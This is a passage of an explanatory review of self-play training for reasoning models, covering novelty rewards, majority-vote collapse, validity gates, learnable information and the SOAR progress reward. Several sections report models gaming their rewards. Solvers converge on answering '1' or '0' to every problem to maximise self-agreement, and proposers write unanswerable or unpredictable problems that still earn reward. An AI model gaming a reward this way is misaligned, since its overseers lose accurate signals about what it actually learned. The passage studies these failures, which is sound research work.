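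Dropout didn't help in every setting. When the larger model wrote problems for the smaller one, dropout lowered the solver's average from 38.8 to 37.4. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, self-play brought no consistent gain with or without dropout.

The method also applies to the words in a problem rather than the skills needed to solve it. A proposer that can't write about tulips may write about trains and reuse the same equation.

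### New but useless problems

The general objection to novelty rewards is that a problem can be new because nobody had a good reason to write it. A proposer can always combine more unrelated conditions, invent definitions or choose stranger operations. If it were rewarded only for novelty, it could keep producing new but useless problems forever, just as the curious agent could keep watching the television.

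Li and colleagues present one question as an example of growing sophistication by the fifth round, but it shows the danger. In the question, a positive whole number n is "super-divisible" if dividing φ(n) by each divisor of n leaves a prime remainder, where φ(n) is how many positive whole numbers up to n share no factor with n except 1. The task is to find the smallest such n with one further property. But 1 is a divisor of every n, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime, so no super-divisible number exists and the question has no answer.

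The usual reply is that novelty should only be a constraint alongside another reward. In R-Zero and R-Diverse, the novelty terms can reduce the difficulty reward but never add to it. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* gives extra reward for rare problems, but a problem gets no reward at all unless between 50% and 90% of the solver's answers agree. Gibberish that produces ten different answers in ten attempts would get no reward under that rule, and at most a fifth of the maximum reward in R-Zero and R-Diverse.

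This reply depends on the difficulty reward being reliable. If half of the solver's attempts at the super-divisible question happened to give the same number, the question would earn the full difficulty reward, and it would avoid the penalties because it is novel.

With a novelty penalty, a useless problem can earn more than a useful one. Suppose the solver gets half of its chain-rule exercises right and needs more practice, but the memory already contains many of them. With the similarities in the earlier example, another exercise would earn 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in R-Diverse, ignoring the small within-batch penalty. A bizarre puzzle that resembled nothing in the memory would earn 0.30 if only 30% of the answers agreed.

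Novelty is safer to reward alongside usefulness, because a strange problem that teaches nothing then receives little reward. *CompassPlay* includes a novelty factor alongside its gradient-based reward. Rewarding usefulness may also make a separate novelty term less necessary, since the proposers in Sundaram and colleagues' experiments kept most of their variety under a progress reward.

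## Why training becomes unstable and what validity checks prevent

The solver, like the proposer, can have an intrinsic reward. When no program can check the answers, many systems count an attempt as a success if its answer matches the solver's other answers to the same problem. This self-agreement reward often improves the solver at first and ruins it later.

### How agreement replaces correctness

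R-Zero's solver earns 1 for giving the majority answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the solver answers 12 on six of ten attempts and 15 on the other four. GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of +0.82 and each 15 an advantage of −1.22, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. Once all ten attempts give 12, they all earn 1, so every advantage is zero and nothing in the reward leads the solver back to 15. A proposer with a learnability reward also earns nothing when the solver is unanimous, as happened in Self-Guided Self-Play when the solver became too predictable.

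He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how a majority answer takes over. They suppose that each round of training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the previous round's model. If the majority answer has probability p before the round, its probability afterwards is

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

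The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β) each round. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% reaches 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real updates raise the probability by less than this, but He and colleagues argue that it still tends to 1 if the majority answer never changes. This holds whether or not that answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

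This process can help the solver, because majority votes are usually more accurate than single attempts. If the majority answers never changed, the solver would eventually give its original majority answer to each training problem every time, and its accuracy would match the accuracy of those answers. The calculation therefore explains an early improvement better than a later collapse. Accuracy on the training problems can fall to near zero only if the majority answers change.

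*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) explains how that can happen. A solver that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself, so it always earns the maximum reward. The solver can learn this shortcut during training when doing so is easier than learning the mathematics.

### From early gains to a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of human-written mathematics problems, using the majority answer from 32 attempts at each problem as the only answer key. With each set, the model's accuracy on the AIME and AMC competitions roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the sets, it essentially matched the accuracy reached by training on the correct answers.

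The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the self-agreement reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with some incoherent text and a final answer of 1.

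A model's reasoning can stay correct even when its final answers become wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its attempts at each problem ended in 0, so 0 was the majority answer and every attempt earned the full reward.

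He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. At first, majority-vote training on DAPO matched or beat training on correct answers. They then varied four training settings across five intrinsic rewards, most of which reward confidence rather than agreement among the model's answers. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

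In 600-step runs, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved the model's AIME and AMC results even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong. He et al. suggest that a model can settle on answers to a few problems without changing how it handles others.

Shafayat and colleagues also think that a steady supply of new problems pushes the model towards a shortcut that works on all of them. A proposer provides such a supply, so self-play probably carries the same risk as training on a large dataset.

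They also tried several remedies. Stopping at the peak works, but locating the peak requires some problems with known answers (1% of DAPO was enough). Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through those problems. In another version, they computed all the majority votes once, using the starting model, and never updated them. Training stayed stable and accuracy was about as good, which suggests that much of the danger comes from letting the solver change the answers it is graded against.

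*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that training with votes taken across rephrased versions of a question also stays stable. Ordinary majority voting led to a sharp decline on the same three models.

### R-Zero's answer keys

R-Zero lies between fixed and constantly changing answer keys, because it recomputes the majority votes once per round. The keys still get worse. Besides the GPT-4o check described earlier, Huang and colleagues ran one with Gemini on a larger sample and got lower figures. The exact level therefore depends on the judge and the sample, but both checks show a steady fall. These are the Gemini figures for two sizes of Qwen3, with each model's average on the mathematics benchmarks:

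| Round | Correct keys, 4 billion parameters | Mathematics average | Correct keys, 0.6 billion parameters | Mathematics average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 70.6% | 27.4 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 53.4% | 27.2 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 50.8% | 25.1 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 44.0% | 25.2 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong answer keys aren't the main cause of the decline. The keys become less accurate at almost the same rate for both models, but the smaller model peaks after the first round and the larger one after the third. They suspect a feedback loop in which training only on self-generated data reduces the model's diversity or amplifies its biases.

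The figures show that no single level of accuracy triggers the decline, but wrong answer keys could still be the cause, since a larger model may tolerate more of them. A better test would correct the keys and leave the questions unchanged.

The answer keys were even less accurate when one model played both roles, falling from 63% accuracy in the first round to 34% in the fourth. The model's average mathematics score also fell after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote.

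R-Zero's difficulty filter is also a crude validity check, because it removes some ambiguous questions along with the very hard ones. Without the filter, the larger model's average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning. But the filter relies on the solver's own votes, so it can't remove a question when six out of ten answers give the same wrong result.

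### Wrong votes that cancel out

R-Zero's larger model was still improving when about half of its answer keys were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each update combines gradients from many problems, and at ordinary batch sizes a problem's gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that problem. A wrong key therefore does much harm only if many other wrong keys push the model in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they largely cancel, while the gradients from correct keys add up.

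Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from correct answers on five models, using the same attempts for both. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction. They estimate that the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems in one batch where the majority answer was wrong.

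They also reversed some of the correct rewards. Reversing up to 30% at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones destroyed it.

These results concern single updates on existing problems. Over a whole run, training on correct answers still worked better. The single-update results are also consistent with the collapses. A solver that starts to favour the answer 1 makes the same error on every problem, so its errors no longer cancel. Self-play may make shared errors more common, because a narrow proposer writes many similar problems and the solver will probably make similar mistakes on them.

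### Seven combinations of rewards and filters

Another way to stabilise self-play is to control which problems enter the training data. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that this matters more than the choice of reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles with GRPO, for up to 700 steps, in a setup modelled on Absolute Zero. The solver must predict what a Python function will print for a given input.

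Their validity gate runs each proposed program twice and admits the problem only if both runs succeed and give the same output. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format gets in. They also varied both rewards:

- **The solver's reward** is either execution-checked, with 1 for matching Python's output, or based on self-agreement. In the second case, an attempt earns the share of the group's 16 attempts that give the same answer.
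- **The proposer's reward** is 1 − s, measured on eight attempts. The execution-checked version takes Python's output as the answer key, and the intrinsic version takes whatever output the proposer claimed.

Pu and colleagues call the execution-checked versions "grounded", but neither one measures progress on outside tasks.

They repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) is 5 when x = 2 and y = −5. Every accepted expression has exactly one value, and the model hasn't seen the language in its earlier training. These are the final accuracies:

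| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Execution-checked | Execution-checked | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Execution-checked | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Execution-checked | Execution-checked | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Execution-checked | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
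| Execution-checked | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, all three runs with the gate learned, and all four without it ended below 0.01. The runs with the gate also got better at predicting inputs and writing code, while the others got worse at both. With the gate on, grading by self-agreement instead of by Python lowered the solver's score by only 4 points. Part of the rise from 0.14 may only reflect the model learning to format its answers correctly, which is a source of early gains according to earlier work cited by He and colleagues.

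### Two routes to collapse

When the solver was rewarded for self-agreement, the runs without the gate collapsed as Shafayat and colleagues describe. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap was close to 1 within about 200 steps, meaning the solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. With the gate on and both rewards intrinsic, the gap stayed near zero. The collapse also occurred in the small language, though less severely, so ambiguous Python programs can't be the only cause.

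An execution-checked solver collapsed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on more than the code and the input. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order each time it runs. The solver cannot predict which order Python recorded, so it gets no more reward for understanding the program than for guessing.

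The small language has no such programs, and its execution-checked solvers didn't collapse without the gate. They finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to where they started. Pu and colleagues say that the language itself serves the same function as the gate. Any benefit from adding a gate for these solvers is also hard to measure, because the test had only 150 expressions. Each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.58 without the gate is barely distinguishable from 0.61 with it.

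Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself and the gate was off, the Python run collapsed faster with an execution-checked proposer than with an intrinsic one. They suggest that the execution-checked proposer wrote cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts could more easily converge on one answer.

The evidence for this paradox is weak because it rests on the speed of two runs that both ended near zero, with no measure of how much repeated runs would differ. In the small language, the final score was higher with the execution-checked proposer (0.38) than with the intrinsic one (0.18), which is evidence against the paradox.

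### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues then made the gate admit some programs that failed its check. At a leak rate of 0.05, each failed program has a 5% chance of getting in. Both rewards were intrinsic in these runs.

The share of invalid problems in the training data depends on both the leak rate and how often the proposer writes invalid problems. If 20% of proposals are invalid, a leak rate of 0.05 makes about 1% of the admitted problems invalid. If 90% are invalid, the same leak rate makes 31% of the admitted problems invalid. The invalid share can therefore grow a lot if the proposer gets worse during training, even if the leak rate stays the same.

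At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on test problems hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20, but only 0.004 at 0.40. Anyone who monitored only test accuracy would have had little warning as the leak grew.

With a strict gate, a broader score that mixes in other kinds of problems reached 0.619. At 0.40 it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so the model had already lost nearly all the benefit of training. The score seemed to hold up longer because it dropped below its starting value only at 0.70, to 0.305. Pu and colleagues treat this as a later stage of the collapse.

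They also tested whether a model becomes robust to a later leak. They trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 0.05. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but at step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strict run. By step 500 it had partly recovered, to 0.481.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which the same leak did almost no damage when it was present from the first step. Either a leak does more harm when it starts late, or results vary a lot between runs. If they vary a lot, the exact leak rate at which training fails is uncertain too.

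### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate keeps training stable under every reward they tested, and that none of those rewards can keep it stable without a strict gate. Their Python runs support both claims, but neither holds in general.

The claim about rewards is narrow because every proposer in the experiment earned 1 − s. The paper's formula lacks Absolute Zero's exception for problems that the solver never gets right, so a program with an unpredictable output earns close to the maximum. This is the noisy TV problem again, and the gate's role is to block problems that the reward encourages.

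Pu and colleagues didn't test whether Absolute Zero's penalty for invalid programs would be enough without the filter. The penalty alone might fail, since some invalid problems would still reach the solver. But in the small language, an execution-checked solver reward was enough to prevent collapse without any gate.

A more serious objection to the claim that a gate is sufficient is that self-agreement led to collapse even on problems that would pass a reasonable validity check. Shafayat's and He's groups both saw this when they trained on human-written competition problems, nearly all of which should have a single correct answer.

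The length of training may explain the difference. Pu and colleagues trained their solver on 8 problems per step for at most 700 steps, or 5,600 problems counting repeats. On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step and saw accuracy peak after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The most stable version in He and colleagues' experiments lasted for nearly 70,000 problems. Longer runs with the gate might collapse as well. Predicting a program's output may also be easier than solving DAPO problems, and Shafayat and colleagues found that easier problems delay collapse. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that valid problems reduce the risk of training on self-agreement but don't eliminate it.

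The gate also doesn't check whether a problem is worth solving. The remainder puzzle would pass, and so would the provable but useless theorems from Self-Guided Self-Play.

### Running out of things to learn

Even with a strict gate, Pu and colleagues' solver eventually stopped improving. When both rewards were checked by execution, it learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly until about step 440, mostly by repeating stored problems, and then stagnated. In the strict run with intrinsic rewards, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training data in the late stages.

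Relaxing the gate didn't help. The share of proposals admitted stayed about the same at leak rates up to 0.20. Pu and colleagues conclude that most proposals were failing because their difficulty no longer suited the solver, and they suggest adding outside problems from time to time. R-Zero's proposer had a similar problem when most of its questions became too easy to earn a reward.

Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of stagnation occurs because the proposed problems stop providing more learnable information, and that neither a better reward nor a better match in difficulty solves this by itself. They measure learnable information with a quantity called epiplexity. To estimate it, they train an observer model on the proposed problems, subtract its prediction error on each token after training from its error when it first saw that token, and add up the differences.

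Random coin flips score close to zero, because practice never reduces the error. A single repeated sentence also scores low, because the model learns it almost immediately. Text with many patterns that take time to learn scores high.

Using Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task, Liu and colleagues found that stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable information. Induction tasks, in which the solver writes the program, contained much more of it than the other two kinds. During self-play, the measured amount of learnable information fluctuated widely instead of rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive.

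They recommend updating the proposer as the solver improves, giving the solver more parameters or more time to reason, and having the system look for outside material suited to its current weaknesses. They didn't train a system with these changes, so the experiments show that the measure and the training both became unstable but not that one caused the other. Their condition that learnable information increase with every round may also be stricter than necessary, since a solver could presumably keep improving if each round brought the same amount of new material.

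This account only partly competes with Pu and colleagues'. A shortage of learnable information fits the slow stagnation of the runs with a gate, but it doesn't explain why a solver fell from 0.14 to below 0.01 without one. That drop requires training that rewards wrong or arbitrary answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated, and that a model can learn a lot from its data without getting better at the tasks people care about.

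## How a reward based on the solver's progress works

The most direct way to find out whether problems are useful is to train a solver on them and then test it on the target problems. SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL), which Sundaram and colleagues released in January 2026 and presented at ICML that year, uses the result as the proposer's reward. The proposer and solver both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but their weights are trained separately.

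### The two-level objective

Let φ stand for the proposer's parameters, θ for the solver's, X for a set of problems with answers, and T for the target problems. SOAR looks for the φ that maximises

E[R(θ′(X), T)], where the proposer φ writes X and θ′(X) = Train(θ, X).

R is the trained solver's accuracy on T, and E is the average over the sets that the proposer might write. The inner level of the objective trains the solver, and the outer level searches for problems that make this training improve its accuracy on the targets. The objective doesn't include the solve rate on X, so an easy problem can receive as much reward as a hard one if it helps equally.

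This is a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. *Learning to Teach* (2018) trained one model to choose data for another, and *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) rewarded a teacher for its student's relative improvement. Sundaram and colleagues also took inspiration from dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples. *Dataset Distillation* (2018) used 100 synthetic images to train randomly initialised networks to 80% accuracy in a few steps.

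Most self-play systems avoid the two-level problem. *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2020) notes that performance after training is difficult to optimise directly, so researchers often use proxies. A learnability reward is one such proxy. Sundaram and colleagues name SEAL (2025) as a recent exception among language models. It rewards a model for how well it performs after training on data it generated.

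### Why not differentiate through the training?

The textbook approach would be to calculate how each small change to the problems affects the solver's final accuracy. Each training update starts from the result of the last, so the calculation has to run backwards through all of them.

*Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation* (Feng, Vedantam and Kempe, 2023) shows with image data that long training runs give unstable gradients. The derivative contains products with one factor for each later training step, and each factor can stretch or shrink the result. If every factor stretches it by 10%, ten steps multiply it by 2.6 and 120 steps by more than 90,000.

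Storage is also a problem. Recording every operation would take terabytes even for a toy network that reads handwritten digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). Saving only the state after each step takes much less storage, but one state of a 3-billion-parameter model with the usual optimiser is about 36 gigabytes. The paper's method saves a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. For 1,024 steps, it stores only about 20 states but does about 11 times as much training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues also found that the exact derivatives of standard training routines were often infinite or unhelpful, so they had to design smoother routines.

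SOAR's solver trains for only ten steps at a time, so storage alone might be manageable. A more basic obstacle is that the problems are text, the solver samples its answers, and accuracy is a count of right answers. None of these changes smoothly, so there is no gradient to compute unless smooth substitutes replace them.

Reinforcement learning avoids all this because it needs only the value of the reward. If π(X) is the probability that the proposer writes the set X, then

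∇E[R(X)] = E[R(X) · ∇ln π(X)],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the proposer's parameters. The only derivative on the right is that of the proposer's own output probabilities, which is easy to calculate. The solver's training can be a black box that takes in a set of problems and returns a number.

### One round of SOAR

The targets come from two collections of competition problems, MATH and HARP, with separate runs for each. Sundaram and colleagues kept only problems that the starting model had failed 128 times, then set half of them aside for final tests. That left 359 MATH targets and 714 HARP targets for training. A round has six steps:

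1. The proposer writes 256 problems with its own answers, and SOAR divides them into four sets of 64.
2. SOAR draws 64 target problems at random and tests the current solver on them.
3. Four copies of the solver train separately on each set, for 10 steps with 8 problems per step. They make 32 attempts at each problem, and the proposer's answers serve as the answer key.
4. Each copy attempts the 64 target problems. Its gain is its accuracy minus the current solver's accuracy, and the average gain of the four copies is the set's reward.
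5. The proposer trains on the four rewards.
6. SOAR discards the trained copies, and the next round starts from the same solver, unless the proposer has earned a promotion for it.

The proposer doesn't see the targets. It always gets the same prompt, which asks for an original, challenging problem in one of MATH's seven subject categories, so the prompt gives some guidance about the targets. The prompt contains no example problems because the proposer often copied them in early experiments. SOAR checks only the format of the proposer's output, and samples again when it doesn't contain a readable question and answer.

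Both roles train with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO. For the proposer, a set's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other sets. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide this difference by the standard deviation.

If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, SOAR takes the problem set with the highest reward and promotes one of the solver copies trained on it to replace the current solver. It chooses the copy with the median gain, rather than the largest, to guard against picking one that was lucky. It also stores the set's 64 problems. Later rewards measure improvement over the new solver, so the proposer can't keep earning rewards for teaching what the solver has already learned.

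### From 1 to 3 correct answers

Suppose that the current solver gets 1 of the 64 target problems right, and that a copy gets 3 right after training. Its gain is 3/64 − 1/64 = 0.031. A whole round might look like this:

| Set | Correct answers of the four copies | Reward | Advantage of every problem in the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 3, 2, 4 | 0.031 | +0.036 |
| B | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.005 |
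| C | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −0.005 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.016 | −0.026 |

Set A tripled the solver's accuracy, but the average reward for the round was 0.004, below the promotion threshold of 0.01. To reach the threshold, the copies have to gain an average of 0.64 correct answers each over three rounds, or 31 extra correct answers out of 3,072.

The signal is coarse because one copy's gain can only change in steps of 1/64, or 0.016. Each copy also gives one answer per target, always choosing the most likely next token. This removes the randomness of sampling but hides partial progress. If training raises the solver's chance of solving a target from 0.1% to 10%, the single answer will probably still be wrong and the reward won't change.

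Harm is also hard to see. The solver started with only one correct answer, so the copies that trained on set D could lose only that one. The reward is −0.016 whether they forgot one fact or lost the ability to do mathematics altogether.

Drawing the targets at random adds noise to the reward. Suppose a set of problems enables the solver to answer 7 more of the 359 MATH targets. There is a 25% chance that none of the seven is among the 64 drawn, in which case the set gets no reward. Averaging over four copies of the solver doesn't help, because they all attempt the same 64 targets. But the other sets in the round are tested on the same targets, so comparing sets is fairer than judging each by its absolute reward.

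In one HARP run plotted by Sundaram and colleagues, the reward moved between about −0.04 and 0.02. It fluctuated at first, then rose steadily from round 18 to round 27, when the solver was promoted. The reward then dropped, as it should when the solver to beat has improved. A second rise from round 80 to round 86 led to another promotion. Sundaram and colleagues interpret this pattern as alternating between searching for useful problems and exploiting them. Some of the movement must be noise, but we can't tell how much from a single curve.

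### Sixty-four problems, one reward

In the example, every problem in set A gets the same advantage of +0.036, whether or not it taught the solver anything. A full run of 200 rounds produces 800 rewards for 51,200 problems.

Suppose that each problem adds an independent amount to the set's reward. A problem's credit then includes the contributions of 63 others, whose combined standard deviation is about eight times that of a single problem (the square root of 63). Training and testing add further noise.

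The shared reward is noisy but not systematically wrong. If chain-rule exercises help, sets with more of them will earn higher rewards on average, so over many rounds the proposer should learn to write more of them. But it will learn slowly, and rare kinds of problem might not appear often enough for their effect to show.

Smaller sets would make credit more precise, but each would change the solver less. Sundaram and colleagues tried sets of 8, 16, 32 and 64 in preliminary runs and chose 64. In a later comparison on MATH, 64 did slightly better than 32.

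Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* that one reward per set was too little in another setting. They trained a generator to paraphrase English Wikipedia articles so that a second model would get better at predicting German text by training on the paraphrases. The obvious solution is to paraphrase in German, but the prompt didn't mention this. The generator didn't reliably find that solution with a single reward for each set of paraphrases, but it did when each paraphrase had its own reward, which they calculated by differentiating through the second model's training. They warn that using one reward per set could in principle take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning.

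SOAR probably has an easier task, because its untrained proposer already writes some useful mathematics problems and training only has to make them more common. An English paraphraser, by contrast, almost never switches to German by chance.

### Why the reward could preserve variety

A learnability reward averaged over a whole set is still highest when all 64 problems are of the highest-scoring kind, as in the earlier four-topic example. With a progress reward, a problem's value depends on what else is in the set. After 60 chain-rule exercises, one more will probably teach the solver very little.

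Suppose that the targets require two skills, algebra and geometry, and that the expected number of extra targets solved is

2.2 × (1 − 2^(−a/16)) + 2 × (1 − 2^(−g/16)),

where a and g are the numbers of algebra and geometry problems in a set of 64. Each additional 16 problems on a skill brings the solver half of what it still has to gain from that skill. With 64 algebra problems, the expected gain is 2.1 targets. With 32 of each, it is 3.2. Algebra is worth 10% more than geometry, but this only shifts the best split to 33 and 31.

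The shared reward passes this incentive on to individual problems. Averaged over many sets, the credit for writing one more algebra problem reflects what it adds to the other 63, so the credit falls as algebra becomes more common. Sharing alone doesn't favour variety. Sundaram and colleagues also trained proposers with a learnability reward shared across each set, but that reward was the plain average of the problems' individual scores, so a near-duplicate counted in full.

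Feng and colleagues give evidence that the value of training data isn't additive. They optimised a synthetic set of 50 images per class, then trained networks on only 10 of those images per class. These networks did much worse than networks trained on a set optimised at 10 per class, and worse even than networks trained on 10 random real images per class, which suggests that the images were useful mainly in combination.

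However, the argument for variety can fail. Near-duplicates add little if a few exercises are enough to learn a skill, but some skills may take more. If the solver needs 40 exercises on a skill before it answers any new target correctly, 64 problems on one skill earn a reward, while 32 problems on each of two skills earn nothing. Such thresholds are plausible in SOAR because it counts only correct answers and trains for ten steps.

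Noise could also preserve variety by keeping the proposer from learning much. A reward that is mostly noise doesn't push the proposer in a consistent direction, so its problems may stay about as varied as they were at the start. High variety is therefore good evidence for the argument only if the problems have also become more useful.

The incentive also applies only within a set. Until a promotion, every round starts from the same solver, so the proposer can earn the same reward again by repeating last round's mixture. Promotion encourages some variety over time because it lowers the reward for problems that teach what the solver has just learned.

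### What the reward still permits

A progress reward removes the incentive to write coin-flip questions, but it still leaves several ways to earn reward without teaching the solver much.

The proposer can overfit to the targets without seeing them. SOAR uses each MATH target about 36 times on average over 200 rounds, so the proposer gets repeated feedback on the same small collection. If 3 of the 64 targets drawn in a round have the answer 2, a set of problems that makes the solver answer 2 to everything would earn 0.031, as much as set A. Tests on the held-out half might not reveal this if 2 is a common answer there too. Ten training steps are probably too few to make the solver do this, but a slight shift towards common answers could change the reward.

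A problem set with useless mathematics could also help the solver on the targets by teaching it to format its answers. A correct answer earns the solver 120 points, but a wrong answer in the required box still earns 10 or 20. Learning the format probably isn't the main effect, because direct training on the hard problems used the same scoring and helped very little.

Another weakness is that SOAR promotes a solver trained on the set with the highest measured reward, and that reward will often be partly due to chance. Choosing the median copy reduces the effect of chance in training, but not in which targets were drawn. Each promotion also stores all 64 problems, including any that contributed nothing.

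Useless problems can survive this way for a long time. One stored problem is to find x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y², and its stored answer is 3, but x can be any number as long as y is half of it. This problem may have been rewarded because of better ones in the same set, or it may have been useful algebra practice despite its wrong answer. The reward doesn't show which. Over many rounds, harmful problems should become rarer because they lower the rewards of their sets, but harmless filler does so only by taking the place of something useful.

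The reward also ignores everything outside the targets. If a set of problems makes the solver better at competition mathematics but worse at writing code, the reward counts only the improvement. And because each test comes after ten training steps, problems that would help only after a hundred receive no reward.

Finally, the proposer can fail to learn for the same reason as the solver. If none of its problem sets leads to extra correct answers, every reward is about zero and it has nothing to learn from. SOAR lets the solver learn from targets it almost never solves, but only if some of the proposer's early problems already help a little.

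### What a run costs

Each SOAR run trained a proposer and a solver, each with 3 billion parameters, and took 48 to 60 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. Sundaram and colleagues call this compute requirement the method's main limitation. The slides for Sundaram's talk *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability* also mention newer experiments with 8-billion-parameter models.

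Most of the computation happens in the inner level. In the published algorithm, a round includes 16 short training runs, in which copies of the solver make about 41,000 attempts at the proposed problems and receive 160 updates. Scoring the same 256 problems by solve rate, with 32 attempts at each, would take about 8,200 attempts and no updates. *CompassPlay* avoids the training runs by using gradients to estimate how much a problem would help.

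## Learnability and progress rewards compared

To find out what the progress reward adds, Sundaram and colleagues trained a second group of proposers with a learnability reward. They changed only the proposer's reward, keeping the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, loop and hyperparameters. Solvers learned more on average from the progress proposers' problems, as measured on the targets used for the progress reward. Those problems were also about three times as varied. However, the experiment had only a few proposers of each kind, and the two rewards also differed in ways other than whether they measured progress.

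### Results on the hard problems

The researchers judged each proposer by how well new solvers did after training on its problems. They combined 128 problems from each trained proposer with the training half of the targets, all of which the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. They then trained two or three fresh copies of the starting model on these problems. Each copy made 32 attempts at every held-out target to measure its pass@32.

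The progress reward needs targets, so Sundaram's group used four progress proposers for MATH and another four for HARP, chosen to cover runs with different numbers of promotions. The learnability reward has no targets, so the group used the same three learnability proposers for every test. They also tested on OlympiadBench, another collection of competition problems, which hadn't influenced any proposer's reward.

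These are the pass@32 scores in percent, with the standard deviation across training runs:

| Solver's training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets alone | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| Targets and learnability proposers' problems | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| Targets and progress proposers' problems | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 4.0 (rewarded on MATH), 11.1 ± 2.9 (rewarded on HARP) |
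| Targets and 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |
| Targets and all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 16.2 ± 0.4 | 13.1 ± 0.9 |

The tables in the paper's February 2026 revision give the same results as those in the first version. The text sometimes differs from the tables, for example by overstating the gains on OlympiadBench, so the figures here come from the tables.

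The starting model could already solve some problems of a kind it had failed 128 times. Its pass@32 was about 8% on MATH, 6.4% on HARP and 5.8% on OlympiadBench, so training on the targets alone added only one or two points. Sundaram and colleagues explain on their project page that this was possible because the final test used new random samples. A problem that the model solves 0.3% of the time has a 68% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, and a 9% chance of being solved in 32 new ones.

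Training that baseline with 128 attempts per problem instead of 32 raised its MATH score by 2.8 points to about 12.4, still well below 19.1. Single attempts rarely succeeded under any method. On MATH, pass@1 was 0.5% with the targets alone, 1.0% with the learnability proposers' problems and 1.6% with the progress proposers' problems.

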